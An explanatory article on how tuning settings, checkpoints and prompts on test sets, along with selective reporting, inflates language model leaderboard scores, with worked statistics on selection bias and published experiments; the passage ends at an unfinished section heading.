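# Tuning on Test Sets and Inflated Scores on Public Language Model Leaderboards

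## What is a test set for, and how can its score be inflated?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed collection of problems and a rule for scoring the answers. Because everyone works on the same problems, researchers can compare models built in quite different ways. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots), consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions at college level. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their scores. Some early leaderboards were informal. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a list that the computer scientist Yann LeCun kept on a personal website in the late 1990s, showing the error rates of different methods on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems,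 reports that technology executives now recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders.

A benchmark score is useful because it gives some indication of how well a model will do on similar problems that weren't used to build it. Developers can make the score a less reliable indicator without doing anything that looks like cheating, and often without noticing. The usual protection is to divide the data before development starts.

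### Why the data comes in three parts

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. A large enough model can memorise those examples. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately trained image and text classifiers on the data used to test them, and every type of model scored between 98.9% and 100%. Such a score is almost no evidence of how well a model will handle new examples, so researchers hold some examples back from training and test on those.

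Two parts are not enough, because training a model involves many choices. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before or outside training, such as the number of training steps or the learning rate (roughly, how far each step moves the parameters). A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. A long run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and the last is not always the best. The natural way to choose among the candidates is to try them all on labelled examples and keep the one that scores best. If the published score comes from those same examples, the choice has already fitted the model to them slightly.

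Developers therefore split the data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, compare settings and checkpoints on the validation set (also called the development set), and use the test set only to measure the final model. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in its introductory machine learning course, teaches this workflow and adds that validation and test sets both "wear out" with repeated use. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* says the extra set is necessary whenever one might change the conditions of the experiment after the first test. In practice, that is nearly always the case. The strictest version of the rule allows only one look at the test set. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (Silver, 2026) calls it a golden rule "followed by approximately no one".

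### What the score estimates

People use a benchmark mainly to learn how well a model answers questions like the ones in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of questions that its makers could just as well have used. The goal is to know the model's average score over the whole pool. The reported score is an estimate of that average, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different estimate.

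How different? If the model answers a fraction *p* of questions correctly, a single right-or-wrong answer has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the average it estimates:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly, *p* is 0.70 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00042, and the square root of that is the standard error, about 0.0205, or two percentage points. The usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) therefore runs from 66% to 74%. Five hundred questions is a realistic size, since SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software engineering, has that many problems. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times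 as many questions.

The formula's limits mostly make scores look more exact than they are. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. A model that gets every question right gets a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong on a test of 15 problems (the size they give for AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark). Questions can also come in related groups, as in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Miller found that the error on DROP was three times as large when the calculation accounted for this grouping.

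The standard error also assumes that nobody picked the model *because* of its score on these questions, and this assumption matters more for leaderboards. The standard error describes ordinary luck, which pushes a score up about as often as down. Once somebody has picked a model by its score, the luck no longer averages out, because the candidates with bad luck stay unpublished. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement selection bias, and its size depends on how many candidates there were and how noisy their scores were.

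### Three routes to a higher number

The most direct way to inflate a score is to choose settings or checkpoints based on their test scores. Suppose a team saves six checkpoints of one model, and each would answer 70% of fresh questions correctly. On a 500-question test they score 67.8%, 68.4%, 69.2%, 70.0%, 70.8% and 72.6%, a spread that chance alone could easily produce. The team publishes the 72.6% score, but it should expect the same checkpoint to score 70% on a new set of questions.

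With language models, the setting being tuned is often the prompt, the written instructions that accompany each problem. Silver argues that rewording a prompt after a disappointing test result is hyperparameter tuning on the test set, and that it is harder to spot than changing a learning rate, which can only go up or down, because a prompt can change in endless ways. Silver does not object to careful work on prompts if it is done on a validation set.

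Repeated submission can have the same effect even when the developers never see a question. Suppose a competition website scores a team's answers to a private test set of 500 questions and returns only the score. The team starts at 70.0%. It changes how the model formats its answers, gets 70.6%, and keeps the change. It adds a sentence to the prompt, gets 70.2%, and drops the sentence. After forty rounds, the leaderboard shows 74%. Some of the changes may have helped. The team kept others only because they happened to correct a few answers on these particular questions. Each decision to keep or drop a change uses a little information about the hidden answers. A post on Google's policy blog explains that in such competitions, once a team modifies its model in response to a score on the private test set, the model depends on that test data, and the score can keep rising while true performance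 does not improve.

Concern about tuning on test sets predates leaderboards. A 1973 textbook on pattern classification, which *Datasets* quotes, called the practice "training on the testing data" and remarked that it tends to go unnoticed until new samples arrive. In a cruder version, which needs no feedback loop, a developer submits twenty variants at once and publishes only the best score.

Selective reporting happens after the testing is over. Suppose a company runs its new model on twelve benchmarks, beats a rival on five and loses on seven, then announces only the five wins. Every figure may be accurate, but readers will get the wrong idea of which model is better. The published results are also more likely to reflect luck, because the company picks the benchmarks on which its model happened to do well. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the general problem with a cartoon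 about jelly beans and acne. If researchers test enough colours of jelly bean, one will eventually show a "significant" link to acne by chance, and someone who hears only about that colour has no way to tell that the link is a fluke.

A field can mislead its readers like this even if no single paper is dishonest. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways to make results look better than they are, including the "file drawer", where researchers leave negative results unpublished.

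### How contamination differs

All three invented examples could occur without contamination, the better-known problem in which test questions, or close copies of them, are in the data a model trains on. Google's course describes a spam filter that does suspiciously well on its test emails because many of them duplicate emails in the training set. Leech and colleagues cite Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model whose score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to the test data.

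Under contamination, information about the test reaches the model through its training examples. In the other cases, it influences the model or the published score through the choices of people (or their software), who look at scores and then decide what to keep, change or publish. The remedies differ because a developer could delete every trace of a benchmark from the training data and still pick whichever of six checkpoints happened to score highest on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating repeated evaluation and hyperparameter tuning as a way of overfitting "even without direct contamination".

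Definitions of contamination vary. Leech and colleagues include any influence of test-set information on a model's development, even tuning. This is defensible, but it blurs a practical difference between tuning on a test and training on its questions. An outsider with access to the training data can search it for test questions, but the search won't show how many checkpoints a team tried. Often even that search is impossible. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* reviewed the documentation of 30 models and found that developers had reported the overlap between training data and tests for only nine.

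### Why language models are prone to it

Many benchmarks give developers no data to tune on except the test set. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) examined 17 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Only five had or planned held-out data suited to what the benchmark claimed to measure, while seven had none and gave no sign of adding any. MMLU, by contrast, has a validation set of about 1,500 questions (Wolfe, *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*), so developers have less of an excuse for tuning on its test questions.

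Keeping test answers secret can cause the same trouble. The makers of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, keep the answers to its test questions private, and *VeRO* (2026), a study of agents that improve other agents, notes that researchers therefore report results on GAIA's validation questions. Fregonara and colleagues trace this habit back through earlier work. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, also withholds its test labels, and the developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, kept whichever checkpoint did best on the validation data and reported its score on that same data. The official image-recognition example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, tests the model after every pass through the training data and saves the best checkpoint. It tests on the "validation" split of ImageNet, which the field treats as a test set. In these cases the validation set has become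 the test set and no one has set aside new data for validation, though it would be strange to call all these researchers cheats.

Most test questions are public, although statisticians recommended keeping test data locked away. A developer can download the questions, design a system around them, and run the test repeatedly without leaving a record. WebArena tests agents on 812 tasks set in copies of websites such as Reddit. In 2024 the leading agent, STeP, solved 35.8% of them, more than double the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. *AI Agents That Matter* found that STeP's developers had written rules by hand for the specific tasks. For instance, the agent reached a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the web address. The rule would fail if the site changed its addresses. Hand-written rules suited STeP's developers, who had set out to handle tasks known in advance,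 but the leaderboard would have misled someone choosing a general web agent.

Finally, developers mostly run their own tests. They choose the benchmarks and the evaluation setup, which is everything around the model during a test, such as the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the code that grades the answers. Leech and colleagues see this self-certification as a root cause of inflated results, since the people who measure a model benefit from a high score. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, argues that good scores raise a company's valuation and that a later complaint from an obscure academic does not bring it back down. This argument describes companies' incentives but doesn't establish how often they act on them.

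### Scores that are too high and rankings that are wrong

Inflation can make scores too high and can also put models in the wrong order, but the first can happen without the second. Suppose models A, B and C would answer 70%, 67% and 64% of fresh questions correctly, and all three developers tune on the test set to the same extent, which adds two points to each score. The leaderboard then shows 72%, 69% and 66%, with the models still in the right order. A customer who just wants the best of the three can correctly choose A, but a hospital that needs at least 71% accuracy would make a mistake by buying it.

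For plain sampling luck, too, rankings are sturdier than scores. Two models on the same benchmark face the same questions, so an easy draw lifts both. Miller gives the formula for the standard error of the difference between them:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on each question. If each score has a standard error of 2.05 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points when *r* is 0 and 2.05 points when *r* is 0.5. Some correlation is normal because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

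Fregonara and colleagues conclude from their experiments that tuning on the test set behaves much like the even two-point gain, provided everyone does it. The Max Planck Institute essay calls rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. It warns that language models put these rankings at risk, because nobody outside the companies knows how much each model's training resembled the test, and a worse model may rank higher because its training resembled the test more closely.

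Unequal effort at selection can change the ranking in the same way. In the three-model example, the developers of A and C might each submit once and get scores that happen to match their models' true accuracy. The developer of B might try dozens of variants, none with a true accuracy above 67%, and publish the one that scored highest by luck, at 71%. B, the second-best model, would then rank first, even though only its score is wrong.

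## Why does picking the best of several scores overstate performance?

The developer of model B reached first place with a score four points above the true accuracy of any of its variants, entirely because of luck. An excess of that size is fairly ordinary. It depends on how many variants the developer tries, how many questions the test has and how much of their luck the variants share, and a developer could estimate it before running any tests.

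### The best of twenty equal checkpoints

Picking the better of just two scores is enough to overstate performance. Suppose two checkpoints are both truly 70% accurate, and the luck of the questions independently moves each score to either 68% or 72%, with equal chances. Each checkpoint's score averages 70%. A developer who publishes the higher score publishes 68% only when both checkpoints were unlucky, which happens one time in four, and 72% the rest of the time. The published score therefore averages 71%, one point too high, because the developer discards the lower score.

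More generally, the observed score of checkpoint *k* is its true accuracy plus an error that comes from the particular questions on the test:

$$X_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k$$

The error averages zero for any checkpoint that nobody has picked by its score. Now the developer picks the highest *X*. That score is at least as high as the score of the truly best checkpoint, whichever one that is, and the truly best checkpoint's score averages its true accuracy. The winner's own true accuracy can't be higher than the best one's. Putting the two steps together:

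$$E[X_{\text{winner}}] \;\ge\; \max_k \mu_k \;\ge\; E[\mu_{\text{winner}}]$$

So on average the winning score is too high, or exactly right if one checkpoint is so far ahead that luck can never change the winner. The argument doesn't require errors to be bell-shaped or independent. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves the result for any number of models that share one validation set. Economists call the same effect in auctions the "winner's curse", because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

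Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on the same 500 questions and publishes the highest score. If every checkpoint is truly 70% accurate, each score has a standard error of 2.05 points. If the errors are also independent and roughly normally distributed, the largest of the 20 will average 1.87 standard errors above zero, or 3.8 points. The developer should therefore expect to publish a score of about 73.8% for a checkpoint that will answer 70% of new questions correctly.

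The multiplier, 1.87 here, has no simple formula, but a short calculation gives a ceiling for it. Write σ for the standard error and pick any positive number *t*. The quantity *e* raised to *t* times the largest error is one term in the sum of the same quantity over all *N* errors, so it can't exceed that sum. For normal errors each term averages *e* to the power *t*²σ²/2. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so taking logarithms gives

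$$E[\max_k \varepsilon_k] \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* equals √(2 ln *N*)/σ, and then

$$E[\max_k \varepsilon_k] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

The usual rule of thumb estimates selection bias as the noise times the square root of 2 ln *N*, where *N* is the number of candidates. It gives the right growth rate for large *N*, but it is much too high for the numbers of candidates that most developers try. With 20 checkpoints, it gives 5.0 points instead of 3.8. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web essay with exact values for up to 200 draws, calls the bound "hopelessly inaccurate" for small samples.

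| Checkpoints tried | Expected largest error, in standard errors | Expected excess on 500 questions | Excess by the √(2 ln *N*) rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 points | 6.2 points |
| 200 | 2.75 | 5.6 points | 6.7 points |

The expected excess grows slowly, and most of the growth comes early. The second checkpoint adds 1.2 points, while going from 100 checkpoints to 200 adds half a point. Trying only a handful of settings therefore produces a good part of the bias that a huge search would.

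Picking the best score overstates performance much more when the test is small. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine a competition to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single guesser has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 independent guessers, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. If that happened and the competition announced only the winner's score, the winner would seem able to predict coin flips.

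### Shared questions, shared luck

The 3.8-point figure assumes that each checkpoint's luck is independent of the others'. In practice, all 20 checkpoints answer the same 500 questions, so they share some of their luck, and the shared part doesn't affect which one scores highest.

To see how much this helps, split each error into a part *c* that all the checkpoints share and a part η that belongs to one checkpoint alone:

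$$\varepsilon_k = c + \eta_k$$

If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the private part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The largest error is then *c* plus the largest η. The shared part averages zero, since nobody selected on it, so only the private part contributes to the bias:

$$\text{expected excess} = \kappa_N\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here κ is the multiplier from the table's second column. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (Tan, Simon and Witten, 2014) derived this factor for studies of gene activity, where researchers face the same problem when they pick the largest of thousands of measured effects.

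With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45, and the excess in the example falls from 3.8 points to 1.7. At that correlation, if two checkpoints are each 70% accurate, one is right and the other wrong on 42 of the 500 questions, compared with 210 if their errors were independent. Only those 42 questions can put one ahead of the other. Neighbouring checkpoints of a single training run could plausibly be that similar. Models from different companies are presumably less similar.

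Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test of 3,000 examples. The winner scored 91.73% on average when errors were independent and 91.40% when any two classifiers had a correlation of 0.36. Correlation therefore reduced the overstatement by about a fifth, as the formula predicts. But it also raised the standard deviation of the winning score from 0.18 to 0.35 points, because shared luck still moves that score up or down even though it doesn't help any classifier win. A single published score can be as far off as before, though it is less likely to be too high.

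### How much of the lead is real?

Developers search for the best checkpoint because they believe some are better than others, and they are usually right. Suppose the 20 true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation *s* of one point.

The observed scores now spread out for two reasons, the real differences (variance *s*²) and the private luck (variance *e*², which equals (1 − ρ)σ²). The shared luck drops out again, because it moves the group's average along with everyone's score. The real share of the variance is

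$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

If both kinds of variation are roughly normal, we should expect the same fraction of a checkpoint's lead over the group average to remain on fresh questions. This old formula comes from animal breeding, where it predicts how much of a parent's advantage will reappear in its offspring. Hu and Tang (2026) apply it to language models in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

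In the example with correlation 0.8, *s*² is 1 and *e*² is 0.84, so 54% of the lead is real. The winner should score about 72.5% on average, and its true accuracy should average about 71.4%. Choosing by score therefore finds a checkpoint that is on average 1.4 points better than a random pick, but the published score overstates its accuracy by a little over one point. A developer can't defend the score by pointing out that the chosen model is better than the others, and an inflated score doesn't mean the search was a waste of time.

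If the errors were independent, the winner's lead in the same search would grow to 4.3 points, but only about 0.8 points of it (19%) would be real. Testing every candidate on the same questions therefore leads to a better choice and a less inflated score.

When the candidates differ in quality, the winning score can be "too high" in two senses. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, lists both among several definitions in use. The first is the excess over the true value of the best candidate. In the example, the best of the 20 checkpoints has a true accuracy of about 71.9% on average, so this excess is only 0.7 points. De la Pena and colleagues prove that differences in quality can only shrink this first excess. The second is the excess over the true value of the candidate that won, which is a little over one point in the example. The second is the relevant one for someone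 about to use the winning model, because they will get that model, which may not be the best candidate.

Hu and Tang tested the formula on models from Alibaba's Qwen family that rewrote their own instructions. In each round a model proposed four rewrites, and the researchers scored all of them on 600 questions that had not been used in the rewriting. They then repeatedly split those questions, picked the best rewrite on one part and measured how much of its lead remained on the rest. When they selected on 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained, depending on the model and the task. Across nine settings and a range of test sizes, the formula's prediction of the remaining share was off by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated this share when a few rewrites were disastrous, because those failures inflate *s*² but reveal little about how the good candidates differ from each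 other.

The same quantities determine the excess on a public leaderboard, even if every developer submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries and 500 tasks, on which two entries shared first place with 79.2%. Treating the entries as 173 equal models with independent errors would give an excess of about 4.9 points. They instead drew random samples of tasks from the benchmark, ranked all the entries again on each sample, and measured how far each sample's winner exceeded its own score on the full set. Scaled to the full number of tasks, the excess was 0.9 points. This method preserves both the correlations between entries and their differences in quality, because each sampled task includes every entry's result.

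That is much less than 4.9, but leaders on this benchmark win by small margins. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also checked their method on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. This is a good reason to trust the estimate on average, though it can still be wrong for a particular leader.

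Announcing only new records biases published scores upward even when a developer has a single candidate model. Suppose a new model is truly worse than the current leader by one standard error of the comparison, and its developer publishes only if it scores higher. Hu and Tang calculate that models published under this rule look, on average, 1.53 standard errors better than they are.

### A weaker model with more tries

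The correction for SWE-bench Verified covers only the entries on the leaderboard. It does not account for how many variants each developer tried privately before submitting one, and that number can vary widely between developers.

Suppose one developer has a model that is truly 72% accurate and submits it once to the 500-question test. A rival has variants that are all truly 70% accurate. If the rival also submits once, and the errors are independent, the weaker model scores higher about 24% of the time. If the rival tests 20 variants and publishes the best result, its expected score is 73.8%, and it beats the better model almost 80% of the time.

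Correlated errors make the weaker developer less likely to win, but trying more variants still helps. If all the errors, including the better model's, have a correlation of 0.8, the weaker developer wins about 6% of the time with one try and about 39% of the time with twenty. If both developers tried the same number of variants, that would mostly solve the ranking problem. With independent errors and twenty variants each, the weaker developer would win only about one time in ten. That is less often than when both submit once, because the best of twenty scores varies less than a single score.

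When many classifiers compete, a better newcomer can also fail to match the top score. To their simulated competition of 1,000 classifiers with 90% accuracy, Møllersen and Holsbø added one with a true accuracy of about 91.1%. A score at that level would be significantly better than any single competitor's in an ordinary test. But the added classifier had only a 10% chance of matching the expected top score of the 1,000 weaker ones, so anyone who used that score as the standard to beat would have dismissed a real improvement 90% of the time.

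Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, simulated the two-developer case for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. A family of models with a lower average rating overtook a stronger family, which had one submission, by testing several variants privately and publishing the best. The variants in their analysis can differ in true skill as well as in luck, in which case some of the weaker family's advantage is real and would survive a second round of voting. Only the part of the gain from extra tries that disappears on fresh data is inflation. The formula for *h*² shows that this part is largest when the variants are nearly identical and the test is small.

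### What makes the excess smaller

Adding questions reduces the noise in each score. In the example with 20 equal checkpoints and independent errors, quadrupling the questions from 500 to 2,000 halves the overstatement, from 3.8 points to 1.9. Xu and colleagues give the same rule for leaderboards whose top models are practically tied. When the candidates differ in true accuracy, more questions also lead to better choices. With a correlation of 0.8 and true accuracies that vary by one point, the larger test cuts the overstatement from a little over one point to about 0.4. It also raises the winner's average true accuracy from 71.4% to 71.7%, because luck decides fewer of the choices.

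Observed results follow this pattern. The largest correction that Xu and colleagues found on their 14 benchmarks was 3.86 points, on a part of the LiveBench test suite with only 50 tasks. Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses of their main experiment in advance. Models that chose among their own rewrites using 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on unseen questions, compared with 1 to 5 points when they used 256 questions. These gaps include more than the simple bias derived above, because the models reused the same questions every round and each choice built on earlier scores.

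Trying fewer candidates takes fewer resources but is less effective, because the bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. To halve the excess in the example, the developer would have to cut the checkpoints from 20 to three. That would also lose much of the benefit of searching. In the version of the example where checkpoints vary in quality, the winner's real advantage over a random checkpoint would drop from 1.4 points to about 0.6.

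The most direct remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and rescore it on another. The new questions played no part in the choice, so the errors in its new score average zero again, and the winner of the 20-checkpoint contest should score about 70%. Hu and Tang found that 64 unseen questions were enough to remove the average bias from the improvements their models reported. The typical error of a reported gain (its root mean square) fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still about as large as many of the gains they were measuring, and they estimate that reliably detecting an improvement of a few points would take several hundred questions.

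If no fresh questions are available, a developer can divide the existing ones. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a simple version, in which researchers choose a checkpoint on one half of the questions and score it on both halves. The difference between the two scores estimates the inflation. Choosing on half the questions is noisier, though, and has about 1.4 times the selection bias of choosing on the full test. The result also depends on which questions fall in which half, so Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, split the questions many times and average the results. Because different splits can favour different candidates, their average estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing from a fixed shortlist does on new questions, not how well one particular winner does.

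Both methods work only if the developer makes the final choice before seeing the second score. If the developer in the example rescored all 20 checkpoints on 500 fresh questions and published the best result, the expected excess would again be 3.8 points. The same bias builds up more slowly when a developer rescores only the winner, dislikes the result and goes back for another checkpoint.

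## How much does tuning training settings on the test set raise the score?

The 20 checkpoints in the previous section were hypothetical, but Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect on real models. They chose the training settings twice, once using validation data and once using the test set. Using the test set raised the reported score by between 0.1 and almost 3 points, depending mostly on the size of the test set.

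### A common habit

*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academics, repeats the standard rule that the test set should not guide any choices. Many influential researchers have broken this rule. Those in image recognition had little else to use, because ImageNet has no usable test set, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. The code for three well-known image models (DeiT, BEiT and MAE) labels the validation set "test".

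Picking a checkpoint this way probably does little harm on ImageNet. By default, the PyTorch example described earlier makes 90 passes through the training data and tests on 50,000 images. It cuts the learning rate after 30 and 60 passes, so only about the last 30 checkpoints are serious candidates. If they were all 70% accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the formula from the previous section would give an excess of about 0.2 points.

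Language researchers began tuning settings on the same data they used for scoring when they worked on GLUE, where some of the labelled development sets have only a few hundred examples. Fregonara and colleagues list BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as an example, which is only partly right. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) tried four learning rates on each GLUE task and kept the one that did best on the development set. For the larger of their two models, they also restarted the training several times and kept the best run. But their headline GLUE scores came from the hidden test labels, and they submitted each model only once. They used development scores mainly to compare variants of BERT.

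RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) is a clearer case. Its developers used the same development sets they reported scores on to choose the checkpoint and to pick from six combinations of batch size and learning rate for each task. Their single-model comparison used the median of five runs, which removes the benefit of one lucky run but not of choosing the settings and the stopping point. On the development sets, RoBERTa beat its closest rival, XLNet, on all eight tasks where both had scores. On the hidden test sets for the same tasks, it won four, lost three and tied one. Tuning may not be the reason for this difference, since the hidden-test entries were ensembles (several models combined) and the two teams had prepared them differently.

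Later papers copied the procedure but left out the hidden test. *TRANS-BLSTM* (2020) followed BERT's rule for choosing learning rates and restarts, then reported results on the development data. Its best versions beat BERT's average GLUE score by 0.7 points at the smaller model size and 0.9 at the larger. *Token Dropping for Efficient BERT Pretraining* (2022) tried seven training lengths and five learning rates on a baseline model, ran the four most promising combinations for every model, and took the best validation result. Both papers tuned their baselines the same way as their new models, so much of the inflation should cancel when the two are compared. It won't cancel when one of these scores is compared with a properly tuned score from another paper.

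### An experiment with 36,000 models

Fregonara and colleagues used five benchmarks. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and MNIST-1D turns the handwritten-digit problem into one-dimensional signals. The other three are GLUE tasks, in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), or whether one text follows from another (RTE). The team tested eight architectures (model designs) on each benchmark. For GLUE, these were ready-made language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on the task.

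In each run they drew a random training set and split the unused examples into equal validation and test sets. They then picked 30 configurations at random, each a combination of learning rate, random seed and a few other settings, and trained one model with each. From these 30 models they chose one winner by validation score and another by test score. The gap between the two is

$$\Delta = A(\lambda_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - A(\lambda_{\text{val}}, D_{\text{test}})$$

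where *A* is accuracy, *D*<sub>test</sub> is the test set, and λ<sub>test</sub> and λ<sub>val</sub> are the configurations that won on the test and validation sets. Both terms are scores on the same test questions. The gap can't be negative, because the first winner has the highest test score of all 30. Eight architectures, 30 runs each and 30 configurations per run make 7,200 models per benchmark, or 36,000 in total.

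This average gap is the selection bias described in the previous section. The validation and test sets are random halves of the same leftover examples, so neither is a better guide to quality. The two winners should therefore be equally good on average, and the test-tuned winner's extra points are due to luck.

The table compares the measured gaps with what the simple formula would predict for 30 equally good models with independent errors.

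| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Mean gap, by architecture | Average over the eight | Simple formula | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.12 | 0.5 | 48% |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.8 | 20% |
| MRPC | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.28 | 2.7 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.13 | 3.7 | 41% |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.80 | 4.2 | 26% |

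The real gaps are between a quarter and a half of the simple prediction, and the last column helps to explain why. A random search includes many poor learning rates, and often one configuration scores highest on both sets, in which case tuning on the test set gains nothing. The two methods chose the same configuration in 114 of 240 runs on CIFAR-10 and 97 on MNIST-1D, but in only 28 on MRPC, where the test set is small and fine-tuning is erratic. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) had already found in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* that BERT's results on GLUE tasks can vary substantially between runs that differ only in their random seeds.

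Results on new data support the idea that the extra points from tuning on the test set are luck. Fregonara and colleagues rescored the winning configurations from CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images that other researchers had collected to match the original. The validation-tuned winners averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned winners 86.12%, so test tuning no longer gave an advantage. When they chose configurations directly on CIFAR-10.1, the average rose to 86.55%. That gain of about 0.4 points is more than three times the gap on the original images, but the standard error is also more than three times as large on this smaller and harder set, so the larger gain is about what one would expect.

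### Is the effect small?

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the inflation is real but usually modest. They compare it with the variation between runs that comes from different data splits, settings and seeds. For 35 of the 40 pairs of architecture and benchmark, the mean inflation was smaller than one standard deviation of that variation.

This comparison makes test-set tuning look somewhat less serious than it is, because averaging over more runs reduces ordinary variation without reducing the inflation. On MRPC, the best model's results varied by 1.33 points from run to run. Averaging over 30 runs reduces that variation to about 0.24 points, well below the 0.99 points of inflation.

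The significance test is easy to pass. Because the gap can't be negative, positive gaps in about four of the 30 runs are enough. The effect was statistically significant for all 40 pairs, and on every benchmark except CIFAR-10 it took only about three configurations to reach significance. The sizes of the gaps in the table are much more informative than their significance.

They also tested whether a longer search would widen the gap, by trying 100 configurations instead of 30 for one model on MNIST-1D. The gap was zero in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 before. But they also enlarged the validation and test sets to 10,000 examples, which should make the two methods agree more often. A longer search on the original, smaller test set might well have produced a larger gap.

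### When only one developer tunes on the test set

Reassuringly, the rankings barely changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set. The top model never changed, and the order of all eight architectures stayed the same on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE. On each of MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbours swapped places, but the two models were practically tied.

This holds only if everyone tunes on the test set. The paper acknowledges that a test-tuned model has an unfair advantage over a validation-tuned one, and its MRPC figures show how much this matters. The last column below gives the rank each model would have if it alone were tuned on the test set.

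| Model | Validation-tuned | Test-tuned | Honest place | Place if it alone is test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-small | 86.23% | 87.22% | 1 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.96% | 87.13% | 2 | 1 |
| XLNet-base | 84.78% | 85.83% | 3 | 3 |
| ALBERT-base | 84.30% | 85.65% | 4 | 3 |
| MobileBERT | 82.84% | 84.09% | 5 | 5 |
| ELECTRA-small | 82.54% | 84.12% | 6 | 5 |
| BERT-base | 82.30% | 83.77% | 7 | 5 |
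| DistilBERT | 81.33% | 82.71% | 8 | 6 |

RoBERTa's 87.13% would beat DeBERTa's 86.23% and take first place, although RoBERTa is the slightly weaker model here. Five of the seven models below the top would climb at least one place. On RTE, the leader would also lose first place if DeBERTa alone were test-tuned. On MNIST-1D, either the second or the third model could overtake the leader. On CIFAR-10 and CoLA, the leader would stay first because its lead is larger than the boost.

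These are averages over 30 runs, whereas a leaderboard usually shows one result per model. In single runs, the order of two models this close is nearly random. Assuming the runs vary independently, RoBERTa would beat DeBERTa on MRPC about 44% of the time if neither were tuned on the test set, and about 68% of the time if only RoBERTa were. A single reversal would therefore be little evidence of how either model was tuned, but over many such comparisons, developers who tune on the test set would win more often than they should.

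### Should researchers tolerate it if it is disclosed?

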